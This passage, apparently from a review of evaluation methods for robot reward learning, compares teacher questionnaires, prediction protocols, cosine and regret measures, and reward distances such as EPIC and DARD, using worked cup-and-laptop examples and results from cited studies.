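Each improvement on its own raised the learned reward by about the same amount. The explanation also reduced workload and made the questions seem easier and more understandable. The better starting estimates had no significant effect on any rating, including whether the questions covered important parts of the task. Participants ranked them last on average, but the differences in rank were not significant.

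The study shows that teaching can feel the same even when the learned objective is much better, though with 12 people it could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. The questionnaire also asked about the robot's questions rather than its later behaviour, so teachers might still be able to recognise the better learner.

Watching the learner act does not always help either. In the earlier study by Merker and colleagues with a real arm, five of the 12 participants preferred to hear the robot's explanation, five preferred to watch it carry out its plan and two preferred no guidance. One participant said "seeing the path the robot thought was best" made flaws easier to identify, but participants often misjudged the problem after watching. A single trajectory is hard to diagnose because the robot may move a cup close to a laptop either when it ignores laptops or when it gives too much weight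 to something else.

Teaching takes longer when teachers are wrong about what the learner knows. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons, and so kept teaching what the robot already knew. These teachers needed about 1.1 rounds per feature to reach a set level of accuracy, compared with 0.8 for teachers who always knew what the robot believed. With 20 features, that is about 22 rounds instead of 16.

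### Visible cues and actual learning

Dallas and colleagues compared real with apparent learning in 20 studies, using a scale from no updates, to one after the session, to one after each episode, to one at every step. Among robots that did not combine several ways of learning, the one that looked most like a continuous learner was a scripted robot that never updated, but whose gaze followed the lesson.

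Dallas and colleagues distinguish this illusion of learning from an illusion of influence. In several studies, teachers could decide when and how to correct the robot, but it ignored their corrections or replayed a fixed movement. This was true even when teachers had more ways to intervene, such as pushing, demonstrating and speaking. Teachers could therefore rate their sense of control highly even though they had no lasting control over the robot.

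Misleading cues can still improve teaching. In one reviewed study, a robot that moved to a new position between demonstrations made participants feel that their demonstrations were more varied, and they came to think variety was more important. Both this robot and the stationary one in the comparison group learned only once, after the session, but the moving robot received more diverse demonstrations and performed better.

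The review shows that these illusions occur, but not how common they are. The 20 studies came from a single reference list of 195 papers, and Dallas and colleagues mostly inferred what teachers believed from what each robot displayed.

Observers also make the opposite mistake. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, analysed 816 statements by people trying to make sense of robots that learned by trial and error. Some observers mistook exploration for random behaviour ("The robot is not learning here at all"). Others overlooked gradual progress or attributed a success to luck ("An accidental movement reached the goal"). A third group misjudged the objective itself, thinking, for example, that the robot gave so much priority to avoiding furniture that it got stuck. Hilpert and colleagues conclude that people seem to equate visible task success with learning, though the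 paper gives examples of the three patterns rather than counts.

The learning rule in their simulation shows how a robot can learn without an observer noticing. A cleaning robot earns 1 point for reaching the exit. After every move, it shifts its estimate of that move's value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received plus 0.95 times the estimated value of the next move. Suppose all estimates start at zero and there are no other rewards on the route. When the robot first reaches the exit, the estimated value of its last move rises to 0.1. On its second trip along the same route, the estimate for the move before that rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. Every earlier move still has an estimated value of zero, so the robot starts its third attempt as aimlessly as its first.

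Equating success with learning is especially harmful when the aim is to detect a proxy objective, because a robot that has learned a proxy succeeds in every lesson. Teachers who do this would give the robot with weights (1, 0) top ratings, but might give low ratings to a robot still exploring on its way to (1, 1).

### Faults in rating scales

Researchers often build and analyse rating scales badly. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers from the main human-robot interaction conference between 2016 and 2019 and found only three that applied proper statistical tests to properly designed scales. They do not claim the other papers' conclusions are wrong, and admit to similar faults in their own earlier work.

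One common fault is relying on a single questionnaire item, such as "The robot learned my objective." An objective has several parts, and a teacher who agrees may be thinking of only one of them. Answers to any one item also contain a good deal of random error, which tends to average out over several items about the same thing. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for a complex attitude.

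People also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In one experiment that Schrum and colleagues cite, 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed with a negatively worded version. Pairing positive and negative items helps cancel this bias, but negative wording can confuse people, and Schrum and colleagues make no firm recommendation. Merker and colleagues used such pairs in *Asking Smarter Questions*, with two items per scale.

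Statistical mistakes can make chance results look significant. In about 11% of the papers, researchers tested several items for the same hypothesis without accounting for the higher chance of a false positive. When Schrum and colleagues applied a standard but strict correction, an average of 40% of the results in those papers were no longer significant.

Using a published scale does not guarantee quality. The HRI Scale Database gives the Robotic Social Attributes Scale 85 points out of 100, the Godspeed questionnaire 23 and the Mental Models of Robots scale only 15. The database's team bases the scores on whether a scale's papers contain information on each of 13 points of development and validation, so a low score indicates missing evidence rather than bad questions. Even a flawless scale would measure only what the teacher believes about the learner.

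### What a preset metric leaves out

Interviews can reveal problems that objective measures miss, because those measures contain only the features somebody thought to include. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues also had a real arm carry a knife past a stove and a cat. They measured the arm's distance from the stove as its distance from the centre of the cooktop. Because the stove is large, the arm could pass close to the edge and still be recorded as comfortably far away. Regret computed from that feature would not show the problem, but a person standing in the kitchen could point it out.

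Sometimes people reject behaviour that the metric favours. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes five volunteers who compared short stretches of robot behaviour, with the total reward shown above each. In some comparisons, most preferred the stretch with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Either the reward function had left out something they cared about, or they were judging by appearances. A rating cannot show which, but an interviewer can ask whether the clumsy movement would still bother them if it did the job just as well.

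Participants' comments can also expose a flaw in the teaching method. When the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* told people to focus on one feature, one participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it over the others, and another preferred to balance the features. Simulations confirmed this weakness. Answers about a single feature taught the robot nothing about how to weigh that feature against the rest, and when only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked early and then declined. The user study stopped after ten comparisons per task, when telling people which feature to focus on still seemed purely beneficial.

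*EgoAsk* (2026) examines household robots that learn about people's belongings and habits. When the robot asked the questions, participants felt less burdened by working out what it didn't know. However, one participant's account raised the question of who was responsible for what the robot had not asked about. A test that covers only the topics discussed cannot show whether the conversation missed something important.

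When a teacher first mentions a requirement in an interview, they may have formed it only after the lessons. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. A teacher who has just watched the robot take a certain path may likewise find reasons for having wanted that path. The experimenter should therefore add the requirement to the reference as a dated revision and not treat it as proof of what the teacher meant during the lessons.

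### Asking for predictions first

Interviews would provide stronger evidence if teachers had to commit themselves before seeing what the learner does. A protocol could combine elements from existing studies:

1. After the last lesson, ask the teacher to complete the sentence "The robot believes …" for each part of the task. Mirenzi and Admoni used this wording to check that participants had understood what the robot showed them, and accepted "not sure" as an answer.
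2. Describe a new situation and two or more things the robot could do in it. Ask what the teacher wants it to do.
3. Ask what the teacher expects it to do, with a probability and a reason.
4. Run the learner in that situation and record its choice before showing it to the teacher.
5. Show the teacher the result and ask whether it is acceptable and why, keeping these answers apart from the earlier ones.

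The open question has to come first, because a picture of a laptop in the robot's path would suggest that laptops matter. Asking separately what the teacher wants and what they expect distinguishes cases that a single rating would mix up:

| Teacher wants | Teacher expects | Learner takes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Detour | Detour | No divergence in this case, as the teacher believes |
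| Detour | Detour | Short path | A divergence the teacher has missed |
| Detour | Short path | Short path | A divergence the teacher knows about |
| Detour | Short path | Detour | No divergence in this case, but the teacher underestimates the learner |

Asking teachers for probabilities allows a finer score than counting correct guesses. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose the teacher gives the detour a 90% chance and the robot takes the short path. The score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a 50% prediction. If nine other situations resemble the lessons, and each time the teacher gives the short path a 90% chance and the robot takes it, those predictions score 0.01 each. The average over all ten is 0.09, which looks excellent even though the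 teacher was wrong in the only case that mattered. The experimenter should therefore report separately the situations in which plausible objectives lead to different choices.

Some wrong predictions are also closer than others. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tested how well 39 people had learned a robot's policy, and scored their answers by regret as well as by whether they matched the best response. A teacher's prediction about the cup can be scored by regret too, using the learner's own costs. The robot with weights (1, 0) gives the short path a cost of 1.0 and the detour 1.4, so a teacher who predicts the detour is off by 0.4, and one who predicts a path of length 2.0 is off by 1.0. This scoring works only when the learner has an explicit reward function.

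Two comparisons would help to interpret the scores. In the first, people who know the task but did not see the lessons make the same predictions. If they do as well as the teacher, the teacher's accuracy may come from common sense rather than from knowing this learner. In the second, another group of teachers works with a scripted robot that never updates. If they still expect it to improve, they wrongly believe it is learning, and a confidence rating would have counted that belief as success.

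Asking teachers to predict what the robot will do can take little extra effort. In the study by Richter and colleagues, the virtual robot filled in the puzzle grid after every fifth lesson to show what it knew, and teachers could have predicted the grid just beforehand. But the interviewer should choose at least some of the situations teachers predict. Ayub and colleagues let participants decide which objects to ask for and calculated the robot's accuracy from those requests. One of their two learning systems trained only on the current session's objects and forgot the earlier ones, so a teacher who asked it only for that day's objects would not have noticed the problem.

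## Comparing weights and measuring regret when the intended objective is known

An experimenter who has assigned the teacher an objective can compare it directly with what the learner learned, instead of asking for anyone's opinion. Developers of teaching algorithms do the same in simulation by inventing a teacher with known weights, generating that teacher's demonstrations or choices, and checking what the algorithm learns from them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures that robot researchers use for this check and sorted most of them into two families. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the intended weights. Reward-based measures use the intended weights to score the behaviour that the learned weights produce.

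### Cosine, squared error, relative reward and regret

To compare two lists of weights, researchers often treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (intended₁ × learned₁ + intended₂ × learned₂ + …) ÷ (size of intended × size of learned)

The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A cosine of 1 means that one list is a positive multiple of the other, and a cosine of 0 means that the lists, drawn as arrows, are at right angles. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between each learned weight and the intended one, so it is 0 when all the weights match exactly.

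Reward-based measures start from the trajectory that is best under the learned weights. The returned reward is that trajectory's reward under the intended weights. Relative reward divides the returned reward by the highest reward any available trajectory gets under the intended weights, so a perfect score is 1. When rewards are negative, as in a task made up of things to avoid, Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the fraction. Regret is the difference between the two rewards.

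In the table, the teacher intends the weights (1, 1) for path length and nearness to the laptop, and somebody has moved the laptop onto the short path.

| Learned weights | Cosine | Mean squared error | Path taken | Relative reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Detour | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | Detour | 1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.245 | Detour | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.88 | 0.245 | Short | 0.7 | 0.6 |
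| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 | Short | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The robots with weights (0.3, 1) and (1, 0.3) have the same squared error and the same cosine, 1.3 ÷ (1.41 × 1.04) = 0.88. But the robot with weights (1, 0.3) gives the short path a cost of 1.3 and the detour a cost of 1.4, so it carries the cup over the laptop. The robot with weights (0.3, 1) gives them costs of 1.3 and 0.42, so it takes the detour, as the teacher would. Squared error also penalises a harmless change of scale, as the row for (2, 2) shows. Experimenters can avoid this by scaling both lists of weights to the same size before comparing them.

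Equal errors in the weights have unequal effects here because the two paths differ by 1 in nearness to the laptop but only by 0.4 in length. When a learner takes the wrong path, its regret is at most the sum, over all features, of the error in each feature's weight times the difference in that feature between the chosen path and the best one. Taking the short path would mean a regret of 0.6. For the robot with weights (0.3, 1), the sum is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so its error is too small to cause that mistake. For the robot with weights (1, 0.3), the sum is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is large enough.

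The cosine also depends on the units. If an experimenter doubles the unit of length, every measured length halves, so every weight on length has to double to keep the costs the same. The teacher's weights become (2, 1), and the two robots' weights become (0.6, 1) and (2, 0.3). Both robots behave exactly as before, but their cosines are now 0.84 and 0.95, so the robot that endangers the laptop looks better. Before reporting a cosine, an experimenter should therefore scale each feature by how much it varies across the tasks that matter.

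Relative reward depends on where zero is set. If every trip also has a fixed penalty of 10 for lifting the cup and setting it down, the relative reward of the short path rises from 1.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.7 to 11.4 ÷ 12.0 = 0.95, while its regret stays at 0.6. Regret depends on the scale of the weights, and doubles if the experimenter writes the teacher's weights as (2, 2) instead of (1, 1).

Still, parameter-based measures can detect a wrong objective before it causes any regret. In the original lessons, where the laptop is out of the way, all five robots take the short path and have no regret. The cosine of 0.71 would reveal the problem with the weights (1, 0) before anyone moved the laptop. Parameter-based measures are independent of the particular task, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out, whereas a reward-based measure describes performance in one kitchen and gives no direct information about another.

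### The same weights in two situations

Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate both problems with a robot that drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of arcs and straight lines, and can choose how tightly to turn. Its reward depends on path length and on jerk, a measure of abrupt movement that represents discomfort or risk. The user's weights are (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are equally close to these weights, each with a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01.

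| Destination | Estimate | Returned reward | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | −5.84 | 0.08 |
| First | (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | −5.84 | 0.52 |
| Second | (0.4, 0.6) | −3.56 | −3.39 | 0.17 |
| Second | (0.6, 0.4) | −3.39 | −3.39 | 0 |

On the way to the first destination, the estimate (0.4, 0.6) is clearly better. On the way to the second, (0.6, 0.4) is perfect and (0.4, 0.6) is not. An experimenter who had tested only the first destination would have picked the wrong estimate for the second. (The paper prints the relative reward of the perfect estimate as .1, evidently a misprint for 1.)

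The same reversal can happen with the cup. Suppose the laptop is further from the short path, so that path has a nearness of only 0.2. The teacher prefers the short path, at a cost of 1.2, to the detour, at 1.4. The robot with weights (1, 0.3) also takes the short path. The robot with weights (0.3, 1), which did well before, gives the short path a cost of 0.5 and the detour 0.42, so it takes the detour, with a regret of 0.2.

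Both examples result from how planners turn weights into behaviour. The reward that a fixed learned trajectory earns changes smoothly with the teacher's weights, but when the teacher's weights are fixed, that reward can jump as the learned weights change. With the laptop fully on the short path, a robot with weights (1, 0.39) has a regret of 0.6 and a robot with weights (1, 0.41) has none, although both have a cosine of 0.92 with the teacher. As the second weight increases from 0.41 to 1, the cosine keeps rising but the behaviour stays the same. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that this also happens when a robot can choose from a continuous range of paths. Many different weights make it take the tightest route around one side of an obstacle, until a high enough weight on length makes it switch to the other side.

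### How bad the mismatch can get

Under the first of two worst-case theorems, regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the learner earns, has no upper limit, however close the cosine is to 1, unless it equals 1. The idea is that if two lists of weights are not proportional, they rank some pair of paths in opposite orders. Scaling up the differences between those paths then makes the regret arbitrarily large.

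Suppose, for example, that a teacher gives length a weight of 1 and nearness a weight of 0.01, while the learner gives nearness no weight. The cosine similarity between their weights is 0.99995. If the short path has a nearness of 1,000, its cost under the teacher's weights is 11, compared with 1.4 for the detour, but the learner still takes the short path because it considers only length. If the nearness is a million, the cost rises to 10,001.

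This construction needs features that can grow without limit, and in many real tasks they can't. A tabletop has a finite length, and a cup can only get so close to a laptop. If no feature can differ by more than 1 between two paths, then by the sum described above, regret is at most the total error in the weights. A small weight error is therefore reassuring when the experimenter knows the range of every feature, but a high cosine is not reassuring without those ranges.

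The second theorem, on reward-based measures, states that even if a learner earns all or nearly all of the available reward in a training task, its relative reward can be arbitrarily close to 0 in some test tasks. For example, the robot with weights (1, 0) earns a perfect score in every lesson, but once the laptop is on the short path, its relative reward is 1.4 ÷ (1 + nearness), which is 0.7 when nearness is 1 and 0.1 when nearness is 13.

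### How often the measures disagree

Neither theorem shows how common such cases are, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran experiments on three planning problems. In the first, a mobile robot had to weigh path length, jerk and closeness to people. The second used a driving simulator with four features, such as keeping to the lane and staying clear of another car. In the third, a robot arm served drinks, and eight features described the choice of drink and how the arm moved over a plate and a stove.

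For each problem, they drew 100 random lists of weights between 0 and 1. They picked some of these as the user's true weights and treated all 100 as possible results of learning. For each user and task, they calculated the correlation between cosine and relative reward across the 100 estimates. Repeating this 40 times gave 1,000 combinations of user and task. The table shows average Pearson correlations, which are 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and average Spearman correlations, which are 1 when both measures put the estimates in the same order. The brackets show the lowest and highest Pearson correlations.

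| Problem | Cosine and reward: Pearson | Spearman | Training and test reward: Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.50 | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.56 | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.42 | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) | 0.80 |

With a correlation of 0.45, a straight line accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in reward. The ranges matter more than the averages because the cosine predicted reward almost perfectly for some users and tasks, while for others a higher cosine went with a lower reward.

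Some of the low correlations are harmless. In easy tasks, most estimates with a cosine above 0.5 earned close to the maximum, so the cosine understated how well good learners did. In the dangerous cases, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the normalised relative reward. An average correlation does not separate these cases from the harmless ones.

Training reward was a better guide to test reward in the drinks task than in the driving task, but the driving correlations are stronger than Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest when they call them weak. The average Spearman correlation was 0.76, so an estimate that ranked high in one driving situation usually ranked high in others, even if its margin over other estimates changed. This did not hold for every user, since the correlations went as low as −0.07.

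The experiments used random estimates of the weights and involved no learning. A real algorithm's mistakes are not spread evenly over all possible weights, because they depend on what the lessons showed. In the cup example, every lesson constrains the weight on length and none constrains the weight on the laptop. The random estimates also left out some of the worst errors, because all the weights were positive and so no estimate described a robot drawn towards people or other cars. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that their planning problems are simple and that they did not examine how often the two weaknesses have affected published results.

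### Evidence from learned rewards

Later studies tested related questions with actual learning algorithms. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) studied how a robot should choose the pairs of trajectories it asks a teacher to compare. The standard method picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. Ellis and colleagues argue that this wastes questions, since many different weights lead to the same behaviour. Their method instead picks questions expected to make the remaining candidate reward functions agree in their consequences, for example in how they rank trajectories.

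In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the experimenters then applied the learned reward function to a different make of arm. In another, the algorithm learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, and the experimenters tested the result on a philosophy forum. The new method outperformed the standard one in both tests, and by up to 85% across all the transfer experiments. The teachers were simulated, and the study scored the results by predicted choices and distances between reward functions. It supports the view that exact weights are the wrong target, but because it didn't measure regret, it doesn't show how weight error and regret are related.

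*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) comes closer to a direct test, although it compares rewards instead of weights. It checked how well several learned reward functions ranked 400 withheld demonstrations, then used each one to train a robot's behaviour. Two methods that agreed better with the true ranking produced far worse behaviour than two that agreed less well. A learned reward function may be right almost everywhere but wrong in a small region that is critical for the task.

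Mathematical work on reward models points to the same cause. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough average error on test data guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But no single error threshold is safe for every task, because for any fixed error there are realistic datasets for which regret can still be high. Situations that are rare in the data contribute little to the average error, but a learner searching for high reward may seek them out.

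People's choices can also introduce systematic errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses teachers who judge a situation partly by where it is likely to lead. A teacher may prefer a clip in which the cup is already on the far side of the table, because the cup is close to its destination. A learner that mistakes this preference for a goal in itself may keep the cup hovering there. The paper constructs an example in which even a slight confusion between means and ends leads to severely misaligned behaviour.

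A poor planner can also cause regret, so the experimenter should run the same planner with the intended weights. Any regret that remains comes from the planner. For language models, regret also depends on which ideal the model is compared with. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes two versions of regret. The first compares the full distribution of the model's sampled answers with that of an ideal model that is kept close to its starting point and so still gives some lower-reward answers. The second, temperature-zero regret, considers only the answer that the learned reward ranks highest. The first kind of regret may still be falling after the reward model has learned which answer is best.

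### When nobody can write down the teacher's weights

Outside the laboratory, teachers rarely know their own weights, so experimenters can't compute a cosine or the regret. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, approached the problem from the other side. They wanted to find out whether a person had understood a robot's reward function after an explanation, and proposed four ways to check:

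- In free response, people describe in their own words what the robot cares about and how much. Researchers code the answer as a set of features and comparisons between weights, and divide the number of items that match the robot's by the number of different items in both sets together.
- In feature sub-selection, people pick the relevant features from a list that includes some the robot does not use, and give them weights. The scoring is the same.
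- In preference elicitation, people choose the better of several trajectories, and the score is the share of correct answers.
- In best demonstration, people show what they think is the best trajectory, and the score is based on its regret.

An experimenter can also use metrics like these after teaching, because they measure how similar a person's reward function is to a robot's. In that case, the person answers according to what they want the robot to do. Two of the methods use questions about features and two use questions about behaviour, and Sanneman and Shah proposed adding the four scores to get an overall score.

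*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023) tested four metrics with human participants. Sanneman's *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) reports that a factor analysis of the results found two components. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities that would explain why some measures rise and fall together. One component was feature alignment, which is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's. The other was policy alignment, which is how similar their behaviour is. Four metrics are few for this kind of analysis, so the division needs support from other evidence.

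Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give formulas for one validated metric of each kind:

feature ranking = comparisons both make ÷ all different comparisons made by either

best demonstration = 1 − (best reward − reward of the person's demonstration) ÷ (best reward − worst reward)

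For feature ranking, the teacher orders the features by importance, and each pair of features gives one comparison. If the teacher ranks the laptop first, a person second and path length third, and the robot swaps the last two, the two rankings contain four distinct comparisons. Two of these appear in both rankings, so the score is 0.5.

The second formula uses the robot's rewards because the teacher's are unknown. It divides by the gap between the best and worst rewards, correcting a flaw in the 2021 version, which divided by the best reward alone. With the laptop on the short path, the robot with weights (1, 0) gives the short path a reward of −1.0 and the teacher's detour −1.4. The older formula yields 1 − 0.4 ÷ (−1.0) = 1.4, which is above the perfect score of 1. The newer one yields 0 if these are the only two paths. But adding a roundabout path with a reward of −3.0 raises the same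 demonstration's score to 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

A single overall figure would hide which component is at fault. Suppose the teacher's weights are (1, 0.9) and the laptop is on the short path:

| Learned weights | Feature ranking | Best demonstration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot with weights (1, 0.3) ranks the features in the right order but gives the laptop far too little weight, so it carries the cup over the laptop. The robot with weights (0.9, 1) ranks them in the wrong order but takes the detour. Its regret on these two paths never exceeds 0.08, even if somebody moves the laptop further away. Although the sums are equal, only the robot with weights (1, 0.3) urgently needs another lesson.

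Sanneman and colleagues also found in an experiment that the two kinds of metric can give different results. They showed people simplified maps of a reward function, some much less accurate than others, and then asked them to rank the features and draw the best path. In one set of tasks, the reward depended on the position in a five-by-five grid. The less accurate the map, the worse people did on both metrics, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for feature ranking and −0.68 and −0.63 for best demonstration on the two grids. In another set, where the reward depended on the colours of samples that people had to collect along a path, only feature ranking was significantly related to the map's accuracy.

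Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the colour maps were harder to read. To draw a good path, people had to look up each colour's value and plan a route, whereas the ranking required only the lookup. Similarly, a teacher might know exactly what matters but be bad at finding the best path. Their demonstration would then score poorly even if the robot had learned the right weights.

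## Distances between reward functions

When a robot stores its reward function in a neural network, there is no short list of weights to compare with the teacher's, so an experimenter cannot compute the cosine between them. If the intended objective is available as a function, the experimenter can instead score the same moves with both functions. Subtracting one set of scores from the other is misleading, because two reward functions can give very different scores but lead to the same behaviour, or give similar scores but lead to different behaviour. Researchers have therefore developed distances that ignore differences that don't affect behaviour.

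### Different numbers, same behaviour

Suppose the laptop is on the short path again. The robot can carry the cup straight from the shelf to a tray, or go around by a corner of the table. The table below gives the reward for each move under the intended reward function and two alternatives.

| Move | Intended reward | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf to tray | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Shelf to corner | −0.7 | −4.4 | −0.7 |
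| Corner to tray | −0.7 | 7.6 | −0.7 |
| **Total for the short path** | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| **Total for the detour** | −1.4 | 3.2 | −1.4 |

Reward B looks nothing like the intended reward and heavily penalises the first leg of the detour, but the detour still has the higher total. Reward C differs from the intended reward in only one number, but maximising it sends the cup over the laptop. The Euclidean distance from the intended reward (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 9.9 for B and 0.7 for C.

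Two harmless changes turn the intended reward into B: doubling every number and potential shaping. In its general form, shaping attaches a number Φ, the potential, to each position and rewards the robot for moving to a higher one:

new reward = λ × old reward + γ × Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

Here λ is any positive number. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In B, λ is 2, γ is 1, and the potentials are 0 for the shelf, −3 for the corner and 6 for the tray. The potentials therefore subtract 3 from the reward for going to the corner and add 9 to the reward for going on to the tray, so the detour gains 6 in total, the same as the short path.

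*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by scaling and shaping of this kind. Equivalent reward functions have the same best policies however the environment works. Any other kind of addition to the reward changes the best policy for some reward function in some environment.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' own distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, is zero for equivalent reward functions. Its first step puts each reward function into a canonical form from which the shaping has disappeared:

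canonical reward of a move = its reward + γ × average reward of moves out of its end point − average reward of moves out of its starting point − γ × average reward of all moves

The averages include every possible next position, including the current one, whether or not the robot could get there in one move. In reward B, the potentials add −3 to the move from shelf to corner. On average, they add 4 to moves out of the corner, 1 to moves out of the shelf and 0 across all moves. Since −3 + 4 − 1 − 0 = 0, the shaping cancels out, and B's canonical form is double that of the intended reward.

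The second step takes a sample of moves, called the coverage distribution, and correlates the two canonical rewards across it:

distance = √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so B is at distance 0 from the intended reward. If a reward depends only on the position the robot reaches, the averages are constants, so converting it to canonical form doesn't affect the correlation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) skips that conversion and computes the distance directly from the correlation.

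Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on the regret of a robot that follows the best policy for the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × size of the intended reward × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

K is at least 1, and it grows if the best policies make moves that are rare in the sample. The limit on regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments the robot has never seen. But the limit is loose. For example, if the intended reward is always +1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, total rewards lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. Even with K = 1, the limit is 1,600 × distance, which is more than 200 once the distance passes 0.125 and so rules nothing out. A large distance also doesn't guarantee high regret. If the robot's actions don't affect what happens next, regret can be zero at any distance.

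In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. On a slippery grid, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4, while the best policy for Path follows the edge. Testing the robot only on a grid where every move succeeds would have missed this difference.

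"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares EPIC with two simpler distances. One correlates the total rewards of whole trajectories, and the other searches for the closest equivalent version of a reward function. In a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards its centre, EPIC put two equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart, while the simpler distances gave 0.56 and 0.58. Correlating totals failed because the two rewards' totals differed by an amount that depended on the starting position, which varied between trajectories. The search was inaccurate and took 31 hours for a set of comparisons that took EPIC less than two.

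The most informative experiment used a maze. Simulated teachers taught four reward functions, and Gleave and colleagues trained new agents on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a fifth reward function, Mirage, to make the distance measure fail. It equals the intended reward everywhere except at one remote spot behind the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

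| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Intended reward earned in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, positions only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
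| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance separates good from bad whichever moves are sampled, but for Mirage it fails on two of the three samples. The expert never goes near the remote spot, so Mirage looks perfect on the expert's moves, even though an agent trained on it does as badly as any in the table. Mirage is a clear example of a proxy objective, and an experimenter who computes the distance only on moves from the lessons will not detect it.

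### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as a cup jumping from the shelf to the far side of the room. Gleave and colleagues included them deliberately, because a move that is impossible during teaching may become possible later. But a learned reward comes from a neural network that was not trained on such moves, so its scores for them are arbitrary. These errors affect every canonical reward through the averages.

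*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces these averages with averages over moves predicted by a model of the environment. The model predicts where the robot could get from the start and from the end of each move. One term still pairs places reachable from the start with places reachable from the end, so a few slightly unrealistic moves remain.

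In one test, an agent had to find its way between bouncing balls. Policies trained on a reward network, which had itself been trained directly on a shaped version of the true reward, did as well as policies trained on the true reward. On random moves, EPIC put the network at a distance of 0.69 from the true reward, about as far as an unrelated reward would be, while DARD put it at 0.03. In a second test, with a simulated arm, policies trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 33 points, against 82 for a reward learned from labels. EPIC rated the worse reward as slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly rated it as farther away (0.064 against 0.050).

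These comparisons cover only a handful of reward functions, but the cause is clear enough, because Wulfe and colleagues also tested a reward that was correct for possible moves and random for impossible ones. In the bouncing-balls task, EPIC put it at a distance of 0.64 from the correct reward, and DARD put it at 0. The 0 is right if the environment works the same way after teaching, as DARD assumes, but DARD cannot detect a difference that would appear only if the environment changed. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD where all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, as with a robot that updates in very small time steps, because what remains after the averages cancel is then mostly noise.

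### Upper and lower bounds on regret

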